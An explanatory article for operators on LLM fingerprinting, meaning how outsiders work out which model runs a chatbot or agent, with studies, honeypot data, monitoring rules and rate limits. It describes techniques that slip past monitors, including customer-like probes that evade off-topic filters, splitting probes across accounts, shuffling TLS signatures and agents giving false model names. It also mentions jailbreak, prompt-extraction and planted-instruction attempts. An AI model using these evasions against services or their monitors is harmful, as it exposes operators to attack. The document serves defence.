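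Some thieves resell access instead of using it, and they have more reason to care which model they have, because a buyer will presumably pay more for a leading model than for a small open one. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a campaign in which honeypots recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The groups behind it found exposed endpoints, checked that they worked and sold access to them. But sellers can usually read the model names from an exposed server's model list, so they don't need to analyse the model's answers.

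Attackers with stolen credentials can choose the model themselves. *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published in November 2026 by Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that in several of these break-ins the attackers switched on LLM services that the victim had never activated. This could happen to a company that has no assistant to fingerprint.

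*LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. In one case, attackers made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, or about 17 a second. One resale service left a victim with almost $1 million in costs while charging its own customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models.

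These attackers bypass the public chatbot. They look for keys in public code repositories, hijack logged-in sessions or exploit flaws in the gateways that route requests to models. Mandiant expects them to automate more of the search for exposed keys and vulnerable gateways. Hiding which model runs the shop's assistant would not protect the shop from any of these attacks.

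## Why researchers advise assuming that fingerprinting will succeed

Many attackers don't need to know which model they have reached, but some do, and operators have to decide how far to rely on keeping it secret from them. Pasquini and colleagues warned in their LLMmap paper that effective countermeasures may be difficult or even impossible against a resourceful attacker. Noah Stone of GreyNoise drew the practical conclusion when he told Mello that defenders should "assume fingerprinting may succeed and focus on limiting what happens next". The control he values most is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. He also recommends rate limits, logging and less informative error messages, so he still wants operators to resist fingerprinting, but not to depend on that resistance.

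Zenity Labs gives similar advice about an earlier step, telling operators to assume that outsiders can easily find their AI deployments and are already mapping them. In just over three months, its decoy servers received about 60,000 requests that checked whether a model was running or which software version served it. Only 446 requests asked a model to identify itself, in plain questions such as "Who made you?". These requests are good evidence that strangers look for exposed servers, but they don't show that strangers use methods like LLMmap.

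Two other specialists whom Mello interviewed put more faith in secrecy. Carl Vincent, principal AI security researcher at Straiker, thinks operators can easily avoid fingerprinting if they know their model well enough, though he did not describe how. He compares fingerprinting to learning a web server's version because the server discloses it, which security testers usually rate as a minor finding. He worries that most operators know too little about their models to realise what they are revealing. David Lindner of Contrast Security calls the model's anonymity a vital part of defence in depth, which means using several controls so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm. He thinks anonymity stops attackers from using automated tools to find and exploit known weaknesses across the internet.

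Lindner's position is compatible with Stone's, because an operator can hide the model's name and still prepare for its discovery. Vincent's is harder to reconcile with it. If avoiding fingerprinting really is easy, there is less reason to plan for failure. The case for Stone's advice depends on four claims:

1. Each answer gives some information about the model that wrote it.
2. This information adds up over several answers.
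3. An attacker can collect it with ordinary prompts, so the operator can't simply block the probes.
4. An operator can't remove it without changing behaviour that users want.

### How much one answer gives away

An answer helps identify its source whenever some models are more likely than others to produce it. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well a single ordinary answer identifies a model. They gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, collected 11,000 answers from each model, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. Given one of the remaining answers, the classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

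Much of the evidence was in the choice of words. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". When the researchers shuffled the words of each answer into random order, a classifier still reached 88.9% accuracy. When they replaced the text with a placeholder, leaving only formatting such as headings and bullet points, it reached 73.1%. It reached about 50% with only the first token.

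Style instructions, which an operator might put in a system prompt, did little to prevent fingerprinting. In a test with four small open models, limiting answers to one paragraph of at most 100 words lowered identification accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. Banning formatting lowered it to 91.4%.

All these models came from different companies. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, accuracy was 59.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. A single answer may therefore be enough to identify the developer but not the version.

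Some answers give no information at all. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, asked models to choose from lists of options, 20 times per question. Two similar questions about animals, with the same six options, produced very different results:

| Model | "Which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa?" | "Choose one African animal." |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Lion 20 | Giraffe 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Lion 20 | Elephant 18, giraffe 2 |
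| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Lion 20 | Zebra 17, lion 3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Lion 20 | Lion 20 |

Not every answer gives information, but an attacker can avoid useless questions, and Yan and colleagues automated the choice of questions. They measured information in bits, where one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Telling seven equally likely models apart takes about 2.8 bits. On average, one answer gave about 1.2 bits before the researchers refined the lists of options and 1.8 bits afterwards.

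### Adding up the answers

CAPTA's scoring method shows how weak clues accumulate. Yan and colleagues first put each question to each candidate model about 50 times and recorded how often it chose each option. When an unknown model answers the questions, they look up how likely each candidate was to give those answers and pick the best match:

$$\hat{m} = \arg\max_{m} \sum_{i} \log P_{m,i}(x_i)$$

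Here $x_i$ is the answer to question $i$, and $P_{m,i}(x_i)$ is the probability that model $m$ gives that answer. Adding the logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the probabilities.

Suppose model A answers "blue" to a question 60% of the time and model B does so 40% of the time. One "blue" shifts the odds towards A by a factor of only 1.5. With 30 different questions that have similar splits, if A is answering, about 18 answers will favour A and 12 will favour B. The 12 answers for B cancel 12 of those for A, leaving six, which together shift the odds to about 11 to 1 for A (1.5 multiplied by itself six times).

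With 25 candidate models, CAPTA identified the right one 91.7% of the time after five questions and 99.0% after ten. Closely related models took more questions to tell apart. Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 were often mistaken for each other, and CAPTA needed 21 questions to identify every model at least 99% of the time.

Pasquini and colleagues tested prompts that, unlike Yan and colleagues' questions, were not designed to separate models. They drew three separate sets of 30 at random from Stanford Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions for training models. The prompts were requests for things like a summary, a synonym or a rewritten sentence. Once LLMmap had learned how each model answered them, it identified the right one of 42 models about 90% of the time.

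We can use this result to work out how little information each answer needs to provide. Picking out one of 42 equally likely models takes $\log_2 42$, or about 5.4, bits of information. An observer who is right 90% of the time has removed most of this uncertainty, and Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much can remain.

The remaining uncertainty has two parts. The observer doesn't know whether the guess is right, and a 90% chance of being right leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. In the 10% of cases where the guess is wrong, the true model could be any of the other 41. That adds at most a tenth of $\log_2 41$, or 0.54 bits. The answers must have supplied the rest:

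$$I \;\geq\; \log_2 42 - h(0.1) - 0.1\,\log_2 41 \;\approx\; 5.39 - 0.47 - 0.54 \;\approx\; 4.4 \text{ bits}$$

Here $I$ is the information about the model in all the answers together, and $h(0.1)$ is the 0.47 bits from the first part. For 30 answers, 4.4 bits is about 0.15 bits per answer. LLMmap's three best purpose-built probes also reached 90%, so they must have supplied at least 1.5 bits each on average. Everyday prompts can therefore supply about a tenth as much information per answer as the best probes and still work, if the attacker can send ten times as many.

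The 0.15 bits is a minimum, because the answers may have held more information than LLMmap used, and an average, because some answers probably contributed much more than others. Each answer adds only what earlier ones had not revealed, which is one reason why accuracy stops rising. LLMmap gained little from its standard probes after the eighth.

A longer list of candidates increases the number of answers needed only modestly. For the 238 models in the OpenRouter survey, the same calculation gives 6.6 bits, or about 45 answers at 0.15 bits each. That is about 50% more answers for more than five times as many models. The calculation assumes, however, that the extra models are as easy to tell apart as the first 42, and many of them would be closely related.

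### Whether ordinary prompts are enough

If everyday prompts can identify a model, an operator can't prevent fingerprinting by blocking known probes. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could draw a new random set of prompts and train LLMmap on those. If these prompts resembled the ones honest users send, the operator might be unable to tell them apart.

Which requests look ordinary depends on the service, though. A request for synonyms is normal for a general chatbot but odd for a shoe shop's assistant, which might decline to answer, and thirty unrelated requests in a row would look odder still. An attacker would need prompts that suit the shop, as AdaptPrint's do. The attacker also has to collect answers to the same prompts from every candidate model beforehand.

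White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, tested something closer to the shop's situation. They wanted to help investigators trace scam bots without alerting their operators, so they avoided strange questions. A small Qwen model talked with six models, run under 40 system prompts, about customer support, negotiation and similar subjects. From a few turns of conversation, a simple classifier identified which of the six was replying with 98% accuracy, using word and character patterns, punctuation and reply length. It even distinguished OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B from the larger GPT-OSS-120B 95% of the time.

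The classifier only had to distinguish six models, and the test probably overstates its accuracy. White and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly training on part of one collection of conversations and testing on the rest. They don't report holding out any system prompts, so the classifier had probably been trained on conversations that used the same prompts as the test. An outsider probing the shop's assistant would not have examples of each model running under the shop's system prompt.

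They also tested five real airline assistants. The airlines don't disclose their models, so the researchers couldn't check an identification. Instead they tested whether a program could tell if two conversations came from the same assistant. They scored it by how often it ranked a matching pair above a non-matching one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they removed the first turn, the airlines' names and details such as destinations, the program scored 0.87 from one pair of conversations and 0.93 by combining 50. Deployed assistants evidently have recognisable habits, but these could come from the system prompt as much as from the model.

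### Identifying agents from their ordinary work

An agent can reveal which model it runs on to websites it visits, even if strangers can't talk to it. Yan and colleagues designed CAPTA for this situation. For example, a user asks an agent for the weather, and the agent contacts a weather service. The service first presents a check that looks like a CAPTCHA, the kind of test websites use to keep out bots. The check contains the multiple-choice questions, and the agent answers them to continue its task.

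The researchers tried this with four agent programs, each running seven different models, and no agent refused. With ten answers, they identified the model 94.1% of the time on average, and with 30 answers, 99.7%. When they asked 25 models directly what they were, only 8% of the answers named the exact model.

The agent's software did affect the results. OpenClaw, one of the four programs, warns its model not to trust outside material, and Yan and colleagues think this changed some of the answers. With ten answers, CAPTA identified Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenClaw only 67.1% of the time. Asking each question three times raised this to 96.5%. The extra answers made up for the software's effect here, but they might not if the software changed the model's answers to most of the questions.

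Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, looked mainly at what an agent does. They studied coding agents, in which a program called a harness gives the model its instructions and tools and carries out its commands. Their method, LIDAR, sets three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- **Checking.** The agent fixes a bug. In one version the user tells it to run the tests before finishing, and in the other the choice is left to the agent.
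- **Recovering.** The agent runs some tests and fixes a bug. In one version the first test run fails for a temporary reason.
- **Resolving a conflict.** The agent changes how a program handles usernames. In one version an existing test contradicts the user's instructions.

LIDAR records whether the agent checks its work, how it responds to a failure and whether it follows the user or the test. On one bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it. MiniMax M3 looked at related code and ran the tests.

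Across 24 recent models, LIDAR identified the correct one between 91.4% and 98.9% of the time, depending on the harness, which is the software between the observer and the model. LLMmap was right only 45% to 57% of the time through the same harnesses. A harness can therefore defeat a method designed for chat and still leave enough evidence for one designed for agents.

LIDAR did less well when the model might not be on its list. It correctly identified 71% to 76% of the runs by listed models and mistook 12% to 15% of those by unlisted models for listed ones. The test conditions also made identification considerably easier. Wang and colleagues designed LIDAR for customers who want to check what a provider is selling them, so the observer runs the harness and sees every command. They collected separate reference data for each harness and did not test LIDAR on an unknown harness.

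An outsider may be able to identify the harness too. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues describe a trap for intruding agents. It distinguishes four harnesses by how they handle routine steps. For example, the trap lets the agent find a password, which some harnesses shorten in their own way before the model reads it. The agent then uses the shortened form. In another step, the server keeps the agent waiting and records when the harness times out.

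### Why a model is harder to disguise than an operating system

Operators have successfully disguised other kinds of software. According to a guide on Nmap's website, scanners can tell operating systems apart because each has its own implementation of TCP/IP, the rules computers follow to exchange data over the internet. The differences are incidental, so a web page looks the same to its reader whatever order the server uses for the flags in its packet headers.

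In *Defeating TCP/IP Stack Fingerprinting*, Smart, Malan and Jahanian (2000) built a "fingerprint scrubber", which makes it harder for a remote user to work out a machine's operating system. *Protocol Scrubbing* (Watson, Smart and colleagues, 2004) describes such scrubbers as transparent devices placed in the path of the traffic, and the machine behind one can go on providing the same service. Pasquini and colleagues argue that language models have no equivalent, because the behaviour that identifies a model is also what people use it for.

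Of the available defences, rewriting the answers comes closest to removing the fingerprint. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite the answers of their five models, then trained new classifiers on the results. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing and 91.8% after translation into Chinese. Summarising lowered it to 58.1%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing, but a summary leaves out some of what the user asked for. Because the classifiers were trained on rewritten text, these figures apply to an attacker who knows about the defence, and one who doesn't would probably do worse.

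Rewriting also leaves an agent's actions unchanged. When Wang and colleagues altered the final messages of agents running six of their models, LIDAR's accuracy stayed the same.

Training models on the same data can make them more alike. Sun and colleagues trained a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues, and the accuracy of telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. However, this training works by changing how the models answer.

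The claim that an operator can't remove the signal is weakest for applications that don't need free text. Suppose the shop used a model only to sort emails into "refund" and "other". Each result could carry at most one bit of information. Identifying the model among 42 candidates with 90% accuracy would take at least five results, and in practice many more, because most models would sort most emails the same way.

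Knowing the model well, as Vincent recommends, would help an operator remove its most obvious habits. For example, when Pasquini and colleagues asked Google's Gemma models about themselves, the models gave an evasive reply about protecting their "internal architecture" that no other model in the test gave. An operator could filter out that reply, but Gemma's usual vocabulary and its preferences between options would remain. The main counter-evidence is the security company Lasso's work on disguising models, but none of the experiments described here suggests that avoiding fingerprinting is easy.

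### A rule for the worst case

Stone's advice doesn't imply that every fingerprinting attempt will succeed. Attempts often fail, as LLMmap's did through coding harnesses and in AdaptPrint's tests. Pasquini and colleagues wrote that it "seems unlikely" that anyone can fully hide a model's behaviour and keep the model useful. They based this on experiments rather than a proof, so someone may yet find a better way to hide it.

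The advice is meant for planning around the worst case, so it holds even if fingerprinting fails moderately often. The shop can't choose which attackers it gets, and one who fails today can return with a better tool. Restricting the assistant's power to issue refunds is useful even if nobody ever identifies the model, because it also protects the shop from attackers who don't need to know which model it uses. But if the shop leaves refunds unrestricted because it trusts the disguise, a single correct identification could be expensive.

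The worst case matters more when outsiders can reach the model. Stone notes that attackers can fingerprint a public service before they exploit it, but would have to break into a company's network before probing an internal assistant.

Even if an attacker succeeds, the operator may notice the attempt. Stone recommends logging because he expects fingerprinting to require "sequences of unusual probes that are detectable". That is true of LLMmap's eight standard questions, but the experiment with everyday prompts suggests that a patient attacker could succeed without unusual probes.

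## Monitoring for reconnaissance

The shop can record every message its assistant receives and have a program search the records for signs of fingerprinting. It might examine each message alone, all the messages in one session, or the traffic of many customers together. OWASP's *Input threats*, part of an AI security guide from a software security non-profit, recommends monitoring other sources alongside users' inputs, including the model's outputs, the behaviour of the surrounding system, system logs and signals from other controls. For example, a customer who asks an odd question just after hitting a rate limit may deserve more attention than one who only asks the question.

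### What a monitor can look at

The simplest rules check one prompt at a time. For example, the shop could flag any message that asks the assistant which model it is or who made it. This would catch some of LLMmap's standard questions, but it would also flag curious customers. It would miss every probe that isn't about the model, including the everyday prompts that let LLMmap identify models with about 90% accuracy. The shop could also use a ready-made classifier, a small model trained to recognise hostile prompts. These classifiers mostly look for prompt injection and jailbreaks, so they catch a fingerprinting probe only if it resembles one of those.

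Some probes look harmless unless they are repeated. Bruckner's random-number test, described by the blogger 数字生命卡兹克 (2026) in *AI说不出的随机数，成了鉴别套壳大模型最好的照妖镜*, sends each model the same request 30 times. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 strongly favoured 47. One such request to a shoe shop's chatbot would be odd, but 30 are almost certainly a test. A session-level rule could therefore flag any conversation in which the same question appears more than five times, or which covers several subjects unrelated to shoes.

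An attacker can avoid this rule by opening a new session for each question. LLMmap combines its eight answers without regard to order, so they could come from eight conversations under eight accounts. To catch that, the monitor has to compare accounts, for example by flagging any unusual question that 20 new accounts send on the same day. This second rule would also flag an innocent question that has spread on social media, and it would miss an attacker who gives each account a different question.

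Monitors can also link accounts by their addresses and client software. When a browser or script opens an encrypted connection, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports. Programs differ in the lists they send and in the headers of their web requests. A monitor can condense these details into a short signature and flag a group of new accounts that share an unusual one. GreyNoise used such a signature to study a campaign that tried to make its decoy servers connect to outside machines. The traffic came from 62 addresses in 27 countries, but one signature appeared in 99% of the attacks. GreyNoise concluded that the senders shared an automated tool, and thinks they were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

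Attackers can change these signatures. Akamai's *Bots Tampering With TLS to Avoid Detection* describes bots that shuffled their lists of encryption methods so that each connection produced a new signature. Akamai had counted more than 1.3 billion instances by the end of February 2019, up from 255 million in an earlier count. The shuffling left its own traces, though, and Akamai recognised the same behaviour at several of its customers and attributed it to a tool written in Java. An attacker who types questions into an ordinary browser leaves no such trace, because thousands of customers have the same browser signature.

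If the shop rents its model, it has to do this comparison itself, because the provider receives all the questions from the shop's server and normally can't see the customers' addresses or browsers.

### How MITRE ATLAS classifies model discovery

Security teams often base their detection rules on a shared catalogue of attack techniques. The best-known one for AI systems is *ATLAS* (2020), from the American non-profit MITRE, which still updates it. Its closest entry to LLM fingerprinting is "Discover AI Model Family" (AML.T0014), which covers attackers who find the model's family in documentation or who send "carefully constructed examples" and analyse the responses. A model's family is broader than the exact version that LLMmap is designed to identify.

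ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's purpose. PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Model Family*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS entry, lists identifying a model's family under Discovery. That category covers attempts to understand the AI environment, often after breaking in, while a separate category, Reconnaissance, covers gathering information to plan later operations. The two overlap for a public assistant, because anyone can question the model without breaking in, but an operator who checks only the Reconnaissance techniques will miss this one.

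In the July 2026 edition, MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "Feasible". It rates other entries "Demonstrated" or, as with the use of stolen accounts, "Realized". The lower rating suggests that MITRE had not confirmed a real attack in which somebody fingerprinted a model, although several security companies believe they have recorded attempts.

The catalogue gives little help with writing a rule. D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, links attacks to the "artifacts" they touch, such as files or network traffic, so that defenders know where to look. Its page for *Discover AI Model Family* lists none yet.

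### What honeypots recorded

Most of the public evidence about real probing comes from honeypots. GreyNoise ran decoy Ollama servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. Two addresses produced 80,469 of these in the eleven days from 28 December. They tried more than 73 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and sent the same few prompts again and again:

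| Prompt | Times sent |
|---|---|
| "hi" | 32,716 |
| "How many states are there in the United States?" | 27,778 |
| The question about states, plus today's date and "What model are you?" | 17,979 |
| An empty message | 8,073 |
| A question about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry" | 2,024 |

GreyNoise thinks the senders chose bland questions so they could identify the responding model without setting off alerts. Only the third prompt, about a fifth of the total, is a request for the model's identity. Almost any model will answer 50 to the question about states, so it is better for checking that a model works than for telling models apart. The strawberry question is a little more useful for telling them apart, because some models miscount the letters.

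The senders were requesting models by name, so they may not have needed to fingerprint anything. Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026) describes their aim as finding misconfigured proxy servers that might leak access to commercial models. A sensible answer to "hi" may be enough for that purpose. GreyNoise had previously seen both addresses exploit more than 200 software vulnerabilities, and concluded that a professional attacker was building a list of targets.

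Zenity Labs recorded similar traffic on its decoys from 22 February to 3 June 2026. A few machines can produce very large totals in such data. Two addresses sent roughly 44,000 greetings between them. One sent "Hi" 2,619 times to each of eight Ollama models, and the other sent "hello" about 23,000 times across 31 models while trying 40 different access keys. The decoys also received 446 questions about identity, which came from 57 addresses and were in more than four languages.

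In October 2026 the fraud-detection company Vectoral put 14 decoys online, imitating Ollama, LiteLLM and vLLM, another program for serving models. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Lenhard (2026) reports in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* that the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses over four weeks. Of these requests, 76.5% were for inventory: a list of models, a version number or a health check. Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to generate anything, and about 30 addresses sent attempts to jailbreak a model or extract a system prompt.

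The most common test questions were versions of a riddle about a farmer whose sheep all run away except for a certain number. The answer is the number that stayed, but a careless reader subtracts. The senders changed the numbers each time, so a decoy that stores one correct answer will fail the next test. Lenhard believes they did this to rule out canned responses.

Changing the numbers also defeats a rule that looks for an exact copy of a known question. The operator can get round this by replacing every number with a placeholder before comparing messages. The sender can then change other words, such as "sheep" to "goats", and the operator can respond by comparing messages for similar meaning. But the looser the comparison, the more innocent messages it will match. A sufficiently loose rule might flag a customer who asks how many pairs of shoes remain after a sale.

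Other senders did not vary their questions. One client sent the same multiplication problem 6,408 times, which would trigger even a crude rule against repetition. These requests were probably about a quarter of those that Vectoral counted as using a model without permission.

GreyNoise and Zenity both based detection advice on what they recorded. GreyNoise recommends alerts for rapid requests to several models and for two of the questions it recorded. Zenity's list of suspicious short, repeated prompts includes "hi", "hello" and "ping". An alert for "hi" makes sense on a server that no outsider should be using, but many customers will start with that word on the shop's assistant.

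Decoys have no honest users, so an operator can't use their records to measure how often a rule would flag honest users by mistake. They also attract scanners that try every address on the internet. Someone targeting a particular shop has no reason to visit an Ollama server with no visible link to it, and a careful attacker may recognise a decoy and leave. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI agent correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the clues to look for, compared with 19% without that guidance.

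None of the three companies reports anyone using LLMmap. This is weak evidence that attackers avoid such methods, because anyone using them would mostly target real products.

### Why most alerts would be false

Honest sessions vastly outnumber hostile ones on a real product. Suppose a large retailer's assistant handles a million sessions a day, of which 100 are fingerprinting attempts. Its monitor flags 90% of the attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest sessions. It will raise 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, or 10,089 altogether. The probability that a flagged session is hostile is

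$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%$$

or about one in 112.

Catching every attempt would barely change this, since only 100 of the 10,099 alerts, still about 1%, would be true. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half of the alerts to be true, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one honest session in 11,000.

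If the retailer blocked every flagged session, it would turn away 9,999 customers a day to stop 90 attempts, and another ten attempts would get through. Each blocked attacker would also learn that something in the session had triggered the block, and could return with different questions.

Logging the same alerts doesn't immediately harm the customers, but reading them takes time. If the retailer's analysts spent five minutes on each alert, they would need about 840 hours a day, which is the work of more than 100 full-time staff. The program would have to rank the alerts so that people could read the worst few and keep the rest for later.

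Combining rules can make the list shorter. Suppose the retailer investigates only when a session triggers both a rule about its questions and a rule about its client software. If each rule catches 90% of attempts and wrongly flags 1% of honest sessions, and their errors are unrelated, the pair will flag 81 attempts and about 100 honest sessions. Nearly half of the alerts would be real attempts. But the errors are probably somewhat related. A web developer who tests chatbots for fun may also use unusual software, and would trigger both rules without meaning any harm.

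A small shop with 1,000 sessions a day and the same 1% error rate would get only about ten false alarms a day, which one employee could read. Most alerts would still be false, so automatic blocking would remain a bad idea.

When only the shop's own software should contact a model server, almost any request from outside is suspicious, and the shop can block it without losing customers. The rules from GreyNoise and Zenity suit such servers, although Zenity mainly recommends taking them off the internet altogether.

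### Probes that resemble customers' questions

The 90% detection rate in the example and Stone's expectation of unusual, detectable probes both rest on the assumption that attackers ask questions a monitor can recognise. AdaptPrint is a good test of that assumption because Li and colleagues designed the method to avoid unusual questions.

AdaptPrint instructs the model that writes its questions, Gemini 3 Flash in the tests, to produce something a real user might send, with three to five concrete details and at least one complication, such as a conflicting preference. The question should call for practical judgement, and it should not ask about the target model's identity or look like a fingerprinting test. In a published example for a shopping assistant, a customer wants help choosing between two expensive espresso machines. The customer drinks lattes, their partner likes to experiment, and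 there isn't much space under the kitchen cabinets.

Such a question is useful because its constraints lead one model through much the same reasoning each time, so its answers stay consistent. The decision is still open enough that answers from different models can differ in wording and in how they weigh the constraints.

For each opening question, AdaptPrint sends the target only two messages, the question and a natural follow-up about the answer. The candidate models answer both and continue the target's first answer from three different points. AdaptPrint scores their text against the target's for similar meaning and shared short sequences of text, then picks the candidate with the highest total score. The target's operator can't see any of the work with the candidates. Each target costs about four cents on average.

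With one opening question, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 candidates 56.0% to 65.7% of the time, depending on the question. Two questions raised this to 75.5% and three to 80.6%. With three questions, the right model was among the top three 90.3% of the time, which might be enough for an attacker willing to prepare three attacks. The operator would have received six messages, which could be about an ordinary topic such as coffee machines.

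Li and colleagues checked whether common filters would reject the opening questions. They used Meta's Prompt Guard, which looks for prompt injection, and two filters from OpenAI's Guardrails software. One looks for jailbreaks, and the other tries to detect the user's intent and reject requests unrelated to the service. For comparison, they also ran the probes of three methods with fixed questions: LLMmap, MET (which uses topics from Wikipedia) and ZeroPrint (which uses programming tasks).

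| Method | Flagged as prompt injection | Flagged as jailbreak | Flagged as off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 133 of 144 |
| MET | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 399 of 450 |
| ZeroPrint | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 112 of 180 |
| AdaptPrint | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 3 of 54 |

The off-topic totals are larger because Li and colleagues repeated that test for each of 18 system prompts. They also ran a safety check on the target's answers to AdaptPrint. The check flagged about 1% of them, mostly because the service gave medical or fitness advice.

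Stone's claim holds up well for LLMmap, since a shop that checked for off-topic questions would probably flag nearly all eight probes. It fails for AdaptPrint, at least with these filters. The off-topic filter flagged 5.6% of AdaptPrint's questions, so a session with three of them would have about a 16% chance of triggering an alert, if each question's chance is independent. In the example with a million daily sessions, if a monitor caught 16 attempts instead of 90 and raised the same number of false alarms, those 16 would be mixed in with about 10,000 honest sessions.

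None of these filters was built to detect fingerprinting, and a specialised monitor might do better. The espresso question is about 150 words long and sets out its constraints more neatly than most customers would. An operator could train a classifier to recognise the style of questions that AdaptPrint generates, in effect fingerprinting the model that wrote them. But honest customers also use AI to write messages, and an attacker could ask for shorter, untidier questions. Li and colleagues didn't test such a monitor, and they tested the filters only on opening questions, not on follow-ups.

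The 80.6% is also open to doubt. To save money, the researchers tested only 12 target models, many of them small or inexpensive versions. The candidate list included no Anthropic models. The method correctly matched one target, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, in fewer than 10 of 18 services because the model's long answers lowered its similarity scores. A service that switches between models during a conversation could also cause errors, though two consecutive messages on one subject are likely to reach the same model.

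AdaptPrint needed only two messages to correctly identify the model behind one real service, a chatbot for Python programmers on the platform Poe. The researchers could check the result because the service publicly states that it uses GPT-4o mini.

An attacker who only wants to know which company made the model may need just one answer from it. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models identified the three biggest AI companies almost perfectly from single texts by those companies' models. How well they named the exact model depended on how long it had been public. An attacker could ask the shop a genuine question about shoes and paste the answer into another AI model. A short answer shaped by the shop's system prompt may reveal less than the texts in the experiment, but no rule about suspicious questions could flag the attacker's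 question.

### What an alert is good for

An alert can give the shop early warning of an attack. MITRE notes in ATLAS that attackers can do some of their preparation offline, where it is hard to prevent. In the LLMmap demonstration, the eight probes were the last thing the operator could have noticed before the attack. A shop that spotted the probes could watch the account more closely and test its assistant against published attacks on its model. But an attack might not follow, and someone could identify the model without triggering an alert.

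Logs are also useful after an attack. If the assistant starts recommending a cryptocurrency, the shop's staff can look for earlier sessions with odd questions, then search for other accounts with the same address or client signature. A message that looked ordinary at the time may become informative once they know who sent it. This only works if the shop keeps its logs for longer than the attacker spends preparing. OWASP notes that legal, privacy and technical constraints limit what logs may include, and customers' messages often contain names, addresses and order details.

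When the attacker is an AI agent, defenders may be able to fingerprint it in turn. In one campaign, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks learned which model an attacker was using only because the attacker had left log and configuration files exposed. The decoy services in *Say Shibboleth* are meant to work without such a mistake. Each offers something an intruder would want, such as passwords, and makes the agent complete several ordinary-looking steps to get it.

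Three of the decoys require the agent to state which model it runs on before it can continue. Agents often give a false name, usually that of a model no longer in service. On one of these decoys, 13 of the 15 models tested named an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. The researchers therefore compiled a list of common false names. Their software ignores these and accepts the first plausible name that remains, which was correct in 89% of runs.

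If the agent gives no usable name, the software examines the style of what the agent wrote in the forms. Style alone is much weaker evidence. It identified the right model in 45% of runs on one decoy and 54% on another. When the software used style only if a name was missing, accuracy on these two decoys rose to between 90% and 92%.

An attacker can instruct the agent to give a false model name. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a particular false name, the accuracy of the stated names fell from 95% to 8%. Writing style still identified the right model 77% of the time, though the software already had samples of all six models' writing on that decoy. A method that combined names and style also fell to 8%, because it accepted any plausible name. When the researchers restricted it to names of models whose writing it had samples of, accuracy rose to 79%. An attacker who chose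 one of those names could presumably still cause a misidentification.

Asking for the model's name as part of a routine procedure worked much better than prompt injection. In a separate test with five models, the routine request obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs. A planted instruction to report the model's identity failed in all 30 runs, and every agent recognised it as an attack.

A shop would place these decoys beside its real systems, where customers have no reason to go, so almost any visit would be suspicious. This avoids most of the false alarms that a monitor on the public assistant would raise. Defenders could track which models and harnesses attackers use over time and test their defences against the same software. But many attackers use the same popular models, so a match between two attacks would be weak evidence that the same person carried out both.

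Pasquini and colleagues have begun a small trial on the open internet, and their decoys have recorded real attack attempts. In one, the agent identified itself as DeepSeek-V4.1, running in DeepSeek's own harness. The researchers had used neither that model nor that harness to build the decoys.

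## Rate limits and the number of queries an attacker needs

A monitor can warn the shop that someone may be probing its assistant, but it doesn't block further questions. A rate limit caps how much each user can send, whatever the questions are about, so an attacker can't evade it by writing like a customer. But a limit can prevent fingerprinting only if it is lower than the number of answers the attacker needs, which is usually small.

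### How a limit works

The simplest rate limit counts requests, but one very long message can cost more to answer than dozens of short ones because providers usually charge by the token. Many operators therefore also cap tokens or spending.

The operator also has to choose whose requests to add together. Counting by account works if users have to log in. For anonymous visitors, the shop can count by internet address, but everyone in an office or thousands of mobile network customers may share one address. A limit strict enough to slow one attacker could lock all of them out. A cap on the whole service protects the shop's budget, but a single attacker could use up everybody's allowance.

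The last choice is how to measure the period. With a fixed window, the shop might allow 20 requests in each clock minute and restart the count when the next minute begins. A user could then send 40 requests within a few seconds, 20 at the end of one minute and 20 at the start of the next.

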